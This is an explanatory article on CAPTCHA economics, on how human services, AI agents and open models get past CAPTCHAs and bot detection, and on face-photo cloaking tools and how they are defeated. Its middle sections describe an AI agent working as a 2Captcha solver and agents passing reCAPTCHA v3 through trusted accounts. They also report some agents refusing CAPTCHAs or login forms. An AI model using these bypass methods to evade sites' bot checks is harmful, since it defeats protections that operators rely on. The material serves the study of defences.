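Replacing the test did much less against people than against software. On December 8, 2009, Microsoft added a CAPTCHA called Asirra to its Club Bing website. It asked visitors to pick out the cats from 12 photographs of cats and dogs, so software that read letters couldn't solve it. Forty days later, on January 17, 2010, DeCaptcher was selling Asirra answers for $4 per thousand, double its usual price. When Motoyama and colleagues ordered some, 696 of the 1,494 answers (46.5%) were right, and the median answer took 39 seconds instead of 17.

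The researchers also sent all the services their own version of the cat test, with the question "Find all cats" written in four languages. Most of the services got under 7% right, but ImageToText averaged 40% over 12 days, and its error rate fell as its workers got used to the task. The new type of puzzle made the service slower and less accurate for a while, but adapting to it didn't require a new program.

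### Treating a CAPTCHA as a price

Motoyama and colleagues concluded that CAPTCHAs still distinguished people from programs, since there was no general method of solving them by software in 2010. CAPTCHAs no longer stopped bulk access, because an attacker could buy a million answers for $1,000, but they did make it more expensive. The researchers thought operators should judge CAPTCHAs by comparing that added expense with the value of what the CAPTCHAs protected.

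Their example is e-mail spam. An earlier study estimated that a spam message advertising medicines earned about $0.00001 on average. At $1 per thousand, the CAPTCHA for a new e-mail account costs $0.001. The account therefore has to send 100 messages before it covers that cost:

$0.001 ÷ $0.00001 = 100 messages

If the operator closes the account before then, the spammer loses money. The researchers warned against relying too much on the exact number. It comes from a single study of spam sent from infected computers, and messages from a real webmail account are more likely to arrive.

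The operator can also use this calculation to decide when to add more expensive checks, such as sending a code to the visitor's phone. These checks cost the operator money and annoy customers, so the best time to add them is just before the attacker breaks even, since the CAPTCHA is enough until then. Google was already doing something like this in 2010, asking for a phone code only after a visitor had passed a CAPTCHA and then done something suspicious, such as registering several accounts from one address. Motoyama and colleagues heard that stolen or fake Gmail accounts, which used to cost about $8 per thousand on the underground market, had become hard to find at any price. They offered this as an anecdote and could not separate the effect of the phone codes from that of the CAPTCHA.

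On this view, the same test can protect one site but not another. A tenth of a cent per solution is enough to keep spammers away from a small blog, but it is negligible to someone reselling concert tickets. The price also favors attackers who run large, efficient businesses. Mr. E had thousands of customers, but five to ten of them accounted for 75% of his traffic.

### Prices since 2010

Customers still pay around a dollar for a thousand answers to ordinary text puzzles. When Woods signed up in 2021, 2Captcha charged $0.75 per thousand for these and paid workers $0.30. For a thousand reCAPTCHA puzzles, which took about twice as long, it charged $2.99 and paid $1.01. In 11 hours of nonstop solving, a worker would have earned $1.20 on text or $2.02 on reCAPTCHA. *How Secure is Your Website?* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared five services and found similar rates. *Explaining CAPTCHA*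 (Rijo, 2026), an article in the advertising trade press, gives 2Captcha's prices for September 2026.

| Year | Services covered | Text or ordinary picture, per 1,000 | reCAPTCHA image puzzles, per 1,000 | Worker's pay per 1,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2010 | Eight | $1 to $20 | Not priced separately | $0.50 to $1 | Motoyama and colleagues |
| 2012 | Antigate | $0.70 to $1 | Not priced separately | $0.35 to $1 | Krebs on Security |
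| 2021 | 2Captcha | $0.75 | $2.99 | $0.30 (text), $1.01 (reCAPTCHA) | F5 |
| 2023 | Five (pay at 2Captcha only) | $0.40 to $1.39 | $0.80 to $2.99 | $0.26 (text), $1 (image) | Jin and colleagues |
| 2026 | 2Captcha | $0.50 to $1 | $1 to $2.99 | Not given | Rijo |

Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, found a wider spread, from $0.10 to $5 per thousand, at seven services. They also quote an earlier estimate that the market is worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year, a range so wide that the market's size is largely unknown. Antigate, the cheapest good service of 2009, is still in business under its other name, Anti-Captcha, and Ousat and colleagues give its prices as $2 to $5 per thousand. CAPTCHAs have changed a lot since 2009, so these prices don't mean that the same work has become more expensive.

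Ousat and colleagues tested the seven services on pages they had built, and the services got past every defense that relied on a visible puzzle. They succeeded only 23% of the time, on average, against reCAPTCHA v3, which shows no puzzle and scores each visitor on signs such as browser and account history.

### From hired people to software

Four of the five services that Jin and colleagues tested in 2023 advertised that people solved every CAPTCHA, while the fifth, CapSolver, advertised that it used only software. The researchers believed CapSolver because its answers came back faster and at steadier intervals than the others' on most types of test. Human services are less regular; Anti-Captcha, for example, had far fewer workers online between 18:00 and midnight UTC, when it is night in Southeast Asia. CapSolver was the cheapest of the five for every type of test and succeeded more than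 80% of the time on most of them, but it always failed on one provider's puzzles.

According to Rijo, 2Captcha was using automated recognition first and people only as a fallback by September 2026. Three years earlier, it had been one of the four services that promised human solvers. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also describes services that combine AI models with human labor. The change is hard to measure from outside because customers get the same answer or token either way, and neither study estimates what share of answers now comes from software.

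Even the workers at paid solving services may no longer be human. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI agent worked for 30 days through a worker account at 2Captcha, which lets anyone sign up. The agent solved 70.6% of the puzzles it received, though it had not seen those types of puzzle before.

Using a commercial AI model directly has been expensive by comparison. In *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026), the same agent cost $0.024 per puzzle, or $24 per thousand, which is more than any of the eight services charged in 2010. Wang and colleagues found that general-purpose models needed up to 10 cents for each correct answer on easier puzzles, and ten to a hundred times as much on the hardest ones. They compare this with a human price of 0.5 to 2 cents, but that is well above the rates in the other studies, so the models look more competitive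 than they were. Some attackers may still use them for convenience. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) includes a single unverified remark from a forum user that a general-purpose model had replaced a solving service for opening accounts in bulk.

Free models remove most of that cost. Sivakorn and Gottlieb ran two of them on an ordinary laptop, with no fee per puzzle, and passed most reCAPTCHA sessions. They wrote no new recognition software and did no training, because both models accept the name of any object as a search term. If the puzzle changes from buses to bridges, the solver only has to change the word.

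This undermines the 2010 calculation. The operator had the advantage because somebody had to spend another $10,000 each time the puzzle changed. With a general model that already recognizes the new objects, that cost is close to zero, and a solver can pay for itself in its first hour. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* similarly argues that providers could counter older solvers by cheaply switching puzzles but may lose this advantage against general AI models.

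Operators can still make solving by software expensive by choosing puzzles that current models handle badly. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, cost about $3,122 to test on newly designed puzzles and passed 5.9% of them on the first try. People passed 98.8%, in 31 seconds on average. OpenAI has released much stronger models since, so the software result may already be out of date.

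Even if the new puzzles keep resisting software, they would mostly send customers back to human workers. At the reCAPTCHA wage that Woods reported, about 18 cents an hour, a thousand puzzles at 31 seconds each would cost roughly $1.60 in labor. With a service's margin added, the price would still be only a few dollars. An operator could raise it only by making the puzzle take longer, which would also slow down every real visitor.

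## 2014 to 2026: image and behavior CAPTCHAs against general-purpose AI

By 2014 software could read the distorted words that reCAPTCHA showed visitors. In December of that year Google released reCAPTCHA v2, in which a visitor ticks a box marked "I'm not a robot" while Google examines the browser in the background. If Google is still unsure, the visitor has to pick every square in a grid of photographs that contains, say, a bus. Microsoft's cat-and-dog test, Asirra, had used photographs several years earlier, but Google's version spread much further.

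*CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) reviews the attacks that followed. In 2016 Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis solved 70.78% of the picture challenges by sending the photographs to image-labeling services that used deep learning, and they solved 83.5% of Facebook's image CAPTCHAs the same way. Like Google's house-number reader, the labeling software was built for another purpose. In 2020 Hossen and colleagues reached 83.25% with an object detector trained on a public collection of everyday photographs, taking about 20 seconds per CAPTCHA.

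In 2024 Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer passed reCAPTCHA v2 in every session they tried. They trained a small image classifier on 14,000 reCAPTCHA pictures in 13 categories, and it named the right object in only about 82% of pictures. That was enough because a solver that fails gets another puzzle, and theirs skipped puzzles about objects outside its 13 categories. The background check also affected how many puzzles the solver had to complete. It normally needed a median of two per session, but the median rose to between 5 and 13 when the researchers removed some of the signs that a person was using the browser.

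In October 2018 Google released reCAPTCHA v3, which has no puzzles. It gives each visit a score between 0 and 1, and a low score means the visitor is probably software. The website decides what to do about low scores, and the default cutoff is 0.5. Ousat and colleagues describe two early attacks on v3, both using reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. Akrout and colleagues (2019) taught a program to move the mouse in ways that earned a passing score, and it succeeded 97.4% of the time in a simplified version of the task. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues later trained a program on the live service for months, using the score as the reward, and it passed up to 99.6% of the time.

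Researchers therefore beat the picture grid within about two years and the score within one. Distorted text had done no better.

### What harder tests cost visitors

Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, measured how long users take to solve CAPTCHAs and how frustrating they find them. They paid 1,400 online workers to solve ten types each, 14,000 CAPTCHAs in total. The CAPTCHAs came from services used by popular websites and included picture grids, sliding puzzle pieces, object-rotation games and three kinds of distorted text.

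Older people took longer on every type of CAPTCHA. Solving time rose by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age across types, so a 70-year-old needed about 4.5 seconds more than a 20-year-old. An earlier study of text CAPTCHAs alone had found an effect a third as large. Participants also rated how enjoyable each type was from 1 to 5. Average ratings ranged from 2.76 to 3.94, and the quickest types were not always the best liked.

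Half of the 1,000 people in the main study knew they were there to solve CAPTCHAs. The other half believed they were testing account-creation forms, and a CAPTCHA appeared when they pressed the submit button. Average solving times differed between the groups by as much as 57.5%, so studies that simply ask people to solve CAPTCHAs may misjudge how long the same CAPTCHAs take on a real website.

A second study found that between 18% and 45% of participants left after the first CAPTCHA appeared, depending on their pay and which of two settings they were in. People filling in account forms were 120% more likely to leave than people who had come to solve puzzles. These were paid workers who could move on to another job, so the percentages don't translate directly into lost customers. But even a small fraction of that loss at checkout would reduce a website's sales.

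Searles and colleagues also inspected the 200 most popular websites. They found reCAPTCHA on 68 and distorted-text CAPTCHAs on 14, years after researchers had shown that software could read distorted text.

### What AI agents could solve in 2026

A general-purpose AI agent can look at a web page, click, drag and type, which is all a visible puzzle requires. In 2026, researchers and vendors published several measurements of how well agents pass CAPTCHAs, with conflicting results.

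Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA in *HLL*, a benchmark released in June. They first showed each puzzle on a clean page, then added clutter and decoys around it and also made five of the ten kinds harder. In a last version, which covered eight kinds, a correct answer counted only if the recorded clicks and drags fitted the way a person would work through the puzzle.

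| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Clicks and drags checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

Four of the five models in the table read every distorted text on a clean page, and the fifth read almost all of them, but three of the five averaged about 20% or less across all the clean-page puzzles. Clicking a set of icons in the right order was much harder than reading text, and the best model managed it 55.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the most when its clicks and drags were also checked, falling from 88.0% to 23.8% on the eight kinds of puzzle that had this version. Song and colleagues wrote the rules for the check themselves and did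 not copy any company's bot detection, so these scores are weak evidence of how often agents pass on live websites.

In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents*, Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) to solve CAPTCHAs, raising its success rate on their puzzles from 39.3% to 84.2%. GPT-5.4 solved 56.8% of the same puzzles without special training. For training data, the researchers wrote a program that randomly generates seven kinds of CAPTCHA along with their answers. They used it to produce about 150,000 worked solutions and another 10,000 examples in which a model made a mistake and then corrected it.

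This method works because von Ahn's group required that a program be able to generate the test and grade the answers, and anyone who copies such a program's design can use it to generate unlimited practice material. The 84.2% overstates the trained model's general ability, though, since the test puzzles came from the same generator as the training puzzles. On 26 kinds of real CAPTCHA that it had not trained on, its average rose by only 11.42 percentage points. Its score rose from 36% to 74% on reCAPTCHA v2 and from 16% to 80% on one company's slider, but fell from 73% to 54% on one of the icon tests.

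*Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, by Roundtable, a company that sells bot detection, found that two leading models of 2025 with no special training passed reCAPTCHA v2 60% and 56% of the time. GPT-5 did much worse because it reasoned for so long that the puzzles expired.

A stronger model ran into the same problem in 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes a press account of an Anthropic document on security incidents. According to the account, a Claude model so capable that Anthropic restricts access to it had to pick out the shape that didn't match the others. It went over the same images repeatedly, doubting its conclusions, until the challenge expired. Schneier compared this with unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had finished all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a browser game made of CAPTCHA-like puzzles, and concluded that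 "It's hard to know what to believe right now." A reader commented that they could not get past level 4 because they couldn't work out which squares the game counted as vegetables.

Some of the failures are refusals. Ousat and colleagues left Perplexity's Comet, an AI browser, out of their comparison because it declined to fill in the login forms on safety grounds. Roundtable found that many agents won't attempt a CAPTCHA, but most of them solved it easily when they tried.

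Most of the remaining disagreement comes from how much preparation the solver had. Salman and Bicakci built a solver for reCAPTCHA v2 around an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It passed all 100 sessions on Google's public demonstration page and solved 181 of the 206 puzzles on the first attempt. An operator therefore learns little when the strongest general model fails a puzzle, because a much weaker model prepared for that puzzle may pass it.

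### Adversarial CAPTCHAs

Operators can make a picture harder for software without making it harder for people by adding the kind of faint perturbation that data owners use. Researchers had proposed such adversarial CAPTCHAs by 2020. The operator slightly changes the pixel values of a photograph that people recognize easily, such as one of a bus, so that the solver's model mistakes the bus for something else.

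Ordinary visual noise gives some protection. Google was already showing noisy and distorted photographs in reCAPTCHA, and after Hossen and colleagues trained their detector on similar pictures, it found 73% of the objects in them. Adding noise or advertising banners lowered the score of the AI agent in *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* by between 15.4 and 49.6 percentage points. Salman and Bicakci tested perturbations calculated against a particular model, which do far more damage than ordinary noise of the same strength.

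Their solver combines two models. The first is the small classifier that Plesner and colleagues published, which takes about 4 milliseconds per picture but recognizes only 13 kinds of object. The second is the 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and outputs text. It needs 225 milliseconds per picture but can recognize objects without being trained on them for this task. The solver uses the classifier first and passes the picture to the larger model if the classifier is less than 70% confident or the object isn't one of its 13 kinds. It passes on 30% of pictures and gets 85.4% right overall, against 75.5% for the classifier alone and 80.5% for the larger model alone.

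The solver also uses the larger model's answers as labels to train the classifier. The classifier had never seen taxis, but after training on ten taxi pictures, about as many as two puzzles contain, it recognized 96% of new ones. It recognized 88% of tractors after training on 15 pictures. It recognized only 48% of boats, because the researchers had just six training pictures and a rowboat looks very different from a yacht. Adding a category also lowered the classifier's accuracy on the old ones, by about 7 percentage points after training on five pictures of taxis or tractors and by 17 after training on five pictures of boats.

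Salman and Bicakci then took the operator's side. They assumed that the operator knows about the published classifier but not about the larger model behind it. For each picture, the operator starts with random noise and works out, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's loss. The operator moves each value one step in that direction and repeats this ten times:

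δ ← clip( δ + (1/255) · sign(∇ loss) )

Here δ is the list of changes to the picture, ∇ loss gives the direction in which each change increases the loss, and "clip" limits each change to 4/255, half the customary limit for data perturbations. The calculation resembles the one Goodfellow and colleagues described in 2014, except that the operator takes ten small steps instead of one large one.

The classifier's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 0.0%. The larger model's accuracy on the same pictures fell only from 78.7% to 75.0%, because the operator had designed the perturbations against a different kind of network.

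The solver could then repair its classifier by training it on perturbed pictures labeled by the larger model. About 1,800 pictures, equivalent to 200 puzzles, brought the classifier back to 57.0% on perturbed pictures, and nearly 11,000 brought it to 65.0%. If every label had been correct, the figures would have been 66.8% and 71.0%.

### A simulated year of new perturbations

A real operator wouldn't stop after one attempt, so Salman and Bicakci simulated a contest of twelve monthly rounds. The operator also knew more than before. It could copy the solver's published classifier, training pictures and training procedure, but not the labels that the larger model assigned or the order in which the solver went through the pictures. In each round the operator trained a copy of the solver, designed new perturbations against the copy, and used them on the real solver, which then trained on the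 perturbed pictures.

The contest included four versions of the solver. Two learned from perfect labels, which simulate labels from an expensive and very capable model, and two learned from the labels of the cheap larger model, which were correct for only about 70% of the perturbed training pictures. The table gives the classifier's average accuracy on each month's perturbed pictures.

| Source of labels | Operator knows the training order | Before retraining | After retraining |
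|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | Yes | 28.4% | 60.1% |
| Perfect labels | No | 52.9% | 64.2% |
| Cheap model, about 70% correct | Yes | 58.2% | 62.3% |
| Cheap model, about 70% correct | No | 58.9% | 62.3% |

The solver recovered in every round, even after some new perturbations had cut its accuracy almost to zero. The operator's success depended on how closely its copy resembled the real solver. When the operator had both the labels and the training order, the copy was nearly identical and the perturbations transferred well. The cheap model's mistakes made the copy less similar, because a solver trained on partly wrong labels develops differently from a copy trained on correct ones. Perturbations designed against the copy therefore often fail against the solver.

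Salman and Bicakci checked this explanation by comparing the directions in which a perturbation would have to push each network. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the near-identical copy scored 0.42. Hiding the training order lowered the score to 0.07, and using the cheap model's labels lowered it to 0.02. The wrong labels lowered the solver's accuracy on unperturbed pictures by 2 to 6 percentage points but did not reduce its resistance to perturbations.

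The perturbations lastingly reduced the classifier's accuracy, which settled at 60 to 64% on perturbed pictures, well below the 83.1% it had once scored on clean ones. But the solver had an easier option from the start, because the larger model still got about 75% of the perturbed pictures right, and using it for all nine pictures in a grid would take only about two seconds longer. Over the year, the operator's perturbations mostly just slowed the solver a little.

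This result assumes that the operator never aims a perturbation at the larger model, which favors the solver. Such a perturbation might corrupt the labels that every recovery depended on. The larger model is open-weight, so an operator who guessed which model the solver used could try this. No real operator took part, and each simulated one used the same method for all twelve rounds.

This operator could issue new perturbations every month, yet each set helped only until the solver retrained. The photographer from the opening section gets only one round. But the operator's perturbations aim to mislead a model that has already been trained, and a solver can overcome them by training on them with reasonably accurate labels. Unlearnable examples aim to disrupt training itself, so the solver's recovery doesn't prove that a trainer could overcome them the same way.

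### What operators rely on instead of puzzles

Most operators now try to detect bots without asking visitors to solve a puzzle. Ousat and colleagues searched the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites for the four main bot-detection services and found at least one of them on 35,786 sites. reCAPTCHA v3 accounted for 67% of these, v2 for 25%, Turnstile (a background check from the internet company Cloudflare) for 5%, and hCaptcha (an independent CAPTCHA service) for 3%. The survey may overstate v3's share, because a site can run an invisible check like v3 on every page but usually puts a puzzle only where people sign up or pay.

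These services look at the visitor's device and network and at how the visitor types, moves and clicks. *FP-Agent* (2026) found that this behavior is critical for recognizing AI agents, which otherwise look normal because they use real browsers. Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, reports that agents move directly from one target to the next and pause for a few seconds between actions. Most of the people its model mistakes for agents open a page, click one link and leave. Wrongly flagged visitors have no puzzle to solve, so they can't easily prove the system wrong.

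Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five invisible detection systems, including Roundtable's own. It ran simple scripts, browser-automation tools and AI agents through five ordinary tasks, such as filling in a sign-up form, in 150 sessions per system. The systems detected between 33% and 87% of the sessions, and Roundtable's product detected the most. The two systems that relied mainly on device and network data did worst. Roundtable acknowledged that it had not measured how often each system flags real people, so a system that flagged everybody would have scored 100%. It also ran the bots with their default settings, which a determined attacker would change.

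Ousat and colleagues also tested the defenses against AI agents. Paid solving services do badly against reCAPTCHA v3, probably because an answer produced elsewhere comes with little of the visitor's history, but an agent that controls its own browser can have a history. reCAPTCHA v3 rejected agents every time in a fresh browser and accepted them nearly every time in one with a long-used Google account. The agents didn't have to imitate human mouse movements, although attacks on v3 from 2019 onward had focused on them. Turnstile's decisions didn't depend on the account and depended more on how the agent controlled the browser.

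The researchers conclude from this that an invisible check has to rely on things that ordinary people already have, and that attackers can get those things too. They found that v3 added no measurable cost to each further attempt once an agent had a trusted account. But they ran only 20 trials for each combination, which can't show how Google would treat one account that made thousands of visits in a day.

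Puzzles are still in use. hCaptcha (2026) argues that they raise an attacker's costs and slow attacks down, though most visitors checked under its paid plans never see one. The company sells puzzles, but Ousat and colleagues' results partly support its claim. Only two of their seven solving services offered answers to hCaptcha, and one of those two succeeded 58% of the time on its hardest setting. Google has since moved reCAPTCHA into a larger product called Fraud Defense, which also protects accounts and payments.

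## 2020 to 2022: perturbed face photos and the case that no arms race is possible

In January 2020 Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that Clearview AI, a private company, had copied more than three billion photos from the web to build a system that could name the people in them. Over the next year, two groups of researchers released free tools that perturb a portrait before its owner posts it. The tools are meant to stop a company that collects the altered portrait from recognizing the same person in an ordinary picture from a street camera or a stalker's phone.

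A facial recognition system relies on a feature extractor, a neural network that turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Developers train the extractor on huge numbers of labeled faces until photos of the same person give similar vectors and photos of different people give dissimilar ones. The operator stores the feature vectors of people whose names it knows. To identify someone in a new photo, the system computes that photo's feature vector and finds the closest stored one. Many companies and government agencies buy or license a finished extractor, according to *SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of tools against facial recognition. Adding a person to the system therefore takes a few labeled photos and often no training.

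Both tools try to corrupt the stored numbers. If the numbers under Alice's name are far from those her real face produces, a clean photo of her will match somebody else.

### Fawkes and LowKey

The first tool, Fawkes, came out of the University of Chicago in July 2020. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, explain that the program samples people from a public collection of face photos and picks the one whose features are least like the user's. For each of the user's photos x, it takes a photo t of that stranger and searches for a small change δ that makes the altered photo's features resemble the stranger's:

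minimize distance( Φ(t), Φ(x + δ) ), keeping the visible change in x below ρ

Here Φ is the extractor on the user's computer, which serves as the surrogate model, and ρ limits how different the picture may look. The stranger doesn't have to be in the company's database. The aim is to keep everything stored under Alice's name far from her true features, so that a clean photo of her matches some third person.

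Shan and colleagues measured protection as the share of a user's clean photos that the system misidentified. They reported at least 95%, even when the company used a different extractor from the user's. Ordinary perturbations moved the features only slightly in an unfamiliar extractor, so to reach that figure the researchers first trained their surrogate extractor to withstand small perturbations. Changes designed against this more robust model transferred much better. They then uploaded 50 perturbed photos of a co-author to each of three commercial services and tested them with 32 clean ones. The improved perturbations protected every test photo on all three services. The ordinary ones protected 100% on Microsoft Azure, 34% on Amazon Rekognition and none on the Chinese service Face++.

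LowKey followed in January 2021. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, push a photo's features away from the original instead of toward a stranger, and do it against four extractors at once:

maximize (1/8) · Σ [ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² + ‖f(x) − f(blur(x′))‖² ] − α · V(x, x′)

The sum runs over the four extractors f, x′ is the altered photo, and V estimates how different the two pictures look to a person. A company could try to smooth a perturbation away, so the formula also counts the features of a blurred copy, which favors coarser changes that survive smoothing.

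Cherepanova and colleagues perturbed the reference photos of 100 celebrities out of 530 and uploaded everything to two of the same services. Amazon's first guess was right for 93.7% of test photos when the reference photos were clean and for 0.6% when LowKey had altered them. Azure's figures were 90.5% and 0.1%. In the same test with Fawkes at its strongest setting, Amazon still recognized 77.5% of photos and Azure 74.2%.

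Part of the gap from the 100% that Shan and colleagues reported probably arises because their commercial test involved only one person. Another part comes from their assumption, in most of their own experiments, that the company trains only a simple classification layer on top of a fixed extractor. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues later found that this setup is easy to disrupt. LowKey and a later version of Fawkes each caused errors on at least 93% of photos in this setup, but on 73 to 77% when the system looked for the closest stored photo or retrained the whole network.

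On full-size photos altered with LowKey, Amazon's first guess was still right 11% of the time, and the right person was among its 50 closest matches 32.5% of the time, which would be enough for police drawing up a list of suspects. LowKey also leaves visible spots on the skin, and Fawkes sometimes draws something like a mustache. Both research groups warned that later systems might get around their tools.

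### The one-round game and the many-round game

Radiya-Dixit, Hong, Carlini and Tramèr released their study of the two tools in 2021 and presented it the next year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their complaint is about the order of moves. Researchers had been judging such tools by a game with one round:

1. The owner perturbs a set of photos and publishes them with their correct labels.
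2. The trainer trains a model on them.
3. The trainer runs the model on a clean photo of the owner.

The owner wins if the model names the wrong person and the published photos still look like the originals. The game then stops, whereas a company that has copied the photos keeps them. In the version that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues propose, each round goes as follows:

1. The owner publishes new photos, perturbed with whatever tool is available by then.
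2. The trainer adds them to everything collected in earlier rounds.
3. The trainer chooses a method, possibly one that nobody had in earlier rounds, and trains on any part of the collection.
4. The trainer tries the model on a new clean photo.

Both players may change their strategy between rounds, but only the trainer's change affects old photos. Suppose that in round 10 the trainer finds a method that works despite the perturbations from rounds 1 to 5. The trainer can then use those photos and ignore all later ones, so a better tool in round 11 doesn't help the owner. The owner's perturbations therefore have to withstand every new method the trainer tries for as long as the old photos resemble the owner's face.

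A CAPTCHA operator gets out of this position by changing the puzzle. The researchers conclude that perturbed photos can't lead to an arms race, because in an arms race each side can respond to the other's last move.

### Training on the tools' own output

To test the argument, the researchers used a public collection of more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each run, they treated one celebrity as the owner. They used a tool at its strongest setting to perturb 70% of the owner's photos, which served as reference photos, and left the other 30% clean for testing, along with everyone else's photos. The system gave each test photo the name attached to its closest match. The researchers repeated every experiment with 20 different owners and averaged the results.

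They began with an ordinary extractor called WebFace. It misidentified 55 to 77% of the protected people's test photos, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

Then they acted as an adaptive trainer, who can run both tools because Fawkes is open source and LowKey works on a public website. They ran clean photos of 265 of the celebrities through the tools and trained WebFace for 500 steps to give the clean and perturbed versions of each photo the same name. When they tested it on owners who were not among the 265, the system made no more mistakes on protected people than on anyone else. The retrained extractor also resisted all the tools on a second collection, of 150 celebrities, with no further training.

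Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, had raised this possibility in 2020, when he suggested that his company could use Fawkes to get better at reading altered photos. Ben Zhao, one of the tool's makers, responded in an August 2020 article from the University of Chicago's computer science department, where he worked. He said that training on cloaked photos (his group's term for perturbed ones) would corrupt the model because Clearview wouldn't know which of a person's photos were cloaked. The experiment gets around that objection because the trainer perturbs other people's photos whose clean versions and names are already known, and so doesn't have to sort the collected photos.

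A trainer who wanted to separate perturbed photos from clean ones could do so. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a small image classifier on clean and perturbed photos of 25 people and tested it on photos of 20 others. For both Fawkes and LowKey, 99.8% of the photos it flagged were perturbed, and it caught 99.8% of the perturbed ones. A detector trained only on Fawkes photos recognized LowKey photos about as well, but one trained only on LowKey photos caught just 43.9% of Fawkes photos. Sorting lets a company keep only a person's clean photos, and it also reveals who has tried to hide. The researchers worry that police might take an interest in those people.

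### Waiting for a better model

An oblivious trainer doesn't need the tools. To see how such a trainer would do, the researchers tested each tool against extractors whose developers had not tried to resist it. Fawkes appears twice in the table because its makers released a major update, version 1.0, in April 2021.

| Extractor the trainer uses | Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | LowKey (January 2021) |
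|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace, the surrogate for Fawkes 0.3 | Protects | Protects | Protects |
| Celeb1M, the surrogate for Fawkes 1.0 | Fails | Protects (100% error) | Protects |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face and ArcFace, older standard models | Fails | Protects | Protects |
| MagFace (March 2021) | Fails | Fails | Protects |
| CLIP (January 2021), adapted to faces | Fails | Fails | Mostly fails (16% error) |

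The original Fawkes, which people had downloaded half a million times by April 2021, worked only against the model it was designed to disrupt. The updated version failed against MagFace, released a month earlier. LowKey worked against every ordinary face recognizer and failed only against CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI.

The CLIP result needs some qualification. Nobody was known to run a facial recognition service on CLIP, so the researchers built their own. Unmodified, CLIP identified the person in 83% of clean photos, and LowKey raised its error to 29%. Training it further on faces lifted its accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance. The researchers then averaged the parameters of the two versions, with a weight of 0.6 on the face-trained one. The averaged model was 92% accurate on clean photos, but its error under LowKey was 16%, still twice as high as for unprotected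 people. The researchers reported that weight as a good compromise knowing how LowKey affected the model, which a trainer who had never heard of LowKey couldn't have checked.

The table also shows less about the effect of time than its dates suggest, because every model in it was out by March 2021. It mainly shows that perturbations often transfer poorly to models they were not designed against. To cover a longer period, the researchers used ordinary photographs. They designed adversarial examples against four well-known image classifiers available in 2015, allowing changes of up to 16/255, twice the customary limit. The share of pictures for which those four models ranked the right label in their top five fell from 93% to zero. The researchers then tested 14 classifiers from later years on the same pictures.

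| Classifier | Date | First guess right, clean pictures | First guess right, perturbed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| Dual Path Networks-107 | July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82% | 26% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The perturbations lost much of their strength over five years, though not steadily. The 2020 model still did 26 points worse on the perturbed pictures than on the clean ones. The researchers call the old perturbations nearly ineffective against later models, which is fair if one counts the top five guesses (86% right, against 97% on clean pictures) but overstated otherwise. The pictures were made to fool models that had already been trained, so they are only indirect evidence about photos meant to spoil a face database.

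A further experiment examined whether people who had used the weak version of Fawkes (0.3) could recover by switching to the strong one (1.0). The researchers perturbed half of a person's photos with each version and tested them on Celeb1M, the model that version 1.0 defeats completely. The error was only 6%, because the system looks for the closest match and the photos perturbed with version 0.3 were close enough to the real face to provide one.

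The same mechanism lets clean photos weaken the protection. Shan and colleagues had seen protection fall below 39% once more than 15% of a person's photos were clean. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that, with closest-match identification, a single clean photo among perturbed ones sharply reduced the protection. A trainer could therefore avoid the perturbations by using only pictures posted before the first tool came out in 2020, and most adults who use the internet had some online by then. The researchers argue that even a perturbation that worked on every future model would have come too late for these people.

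A company might hesitate to adopt a more robust extractor if it were less accurate on ordinary photos, which make up nearly all photos. The researchers propose running the most accurate model first and the more robust one only when the first is unsure. With this method, fewer than 2% of clean photos went through both models, and accuracy matched or beat that of MagFace alone. Photo owners could respond by cooperating to disguise one person's photos as another's, so that the first model is confidently wrong. The trainer could then check whether the matching photo is perturbed and, if so, use the more robust model.

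### What the argument assumes

Only the adaptive trainer needs a public tool. Keeping the tool secret would prevent a company from training on its output, but a tool can't serve half a million people and stay secret. Some of this training also happens by accident, because many people have both perturbed and clean photos online under the same name. An extractor trained on such a collection learns to connect the two.

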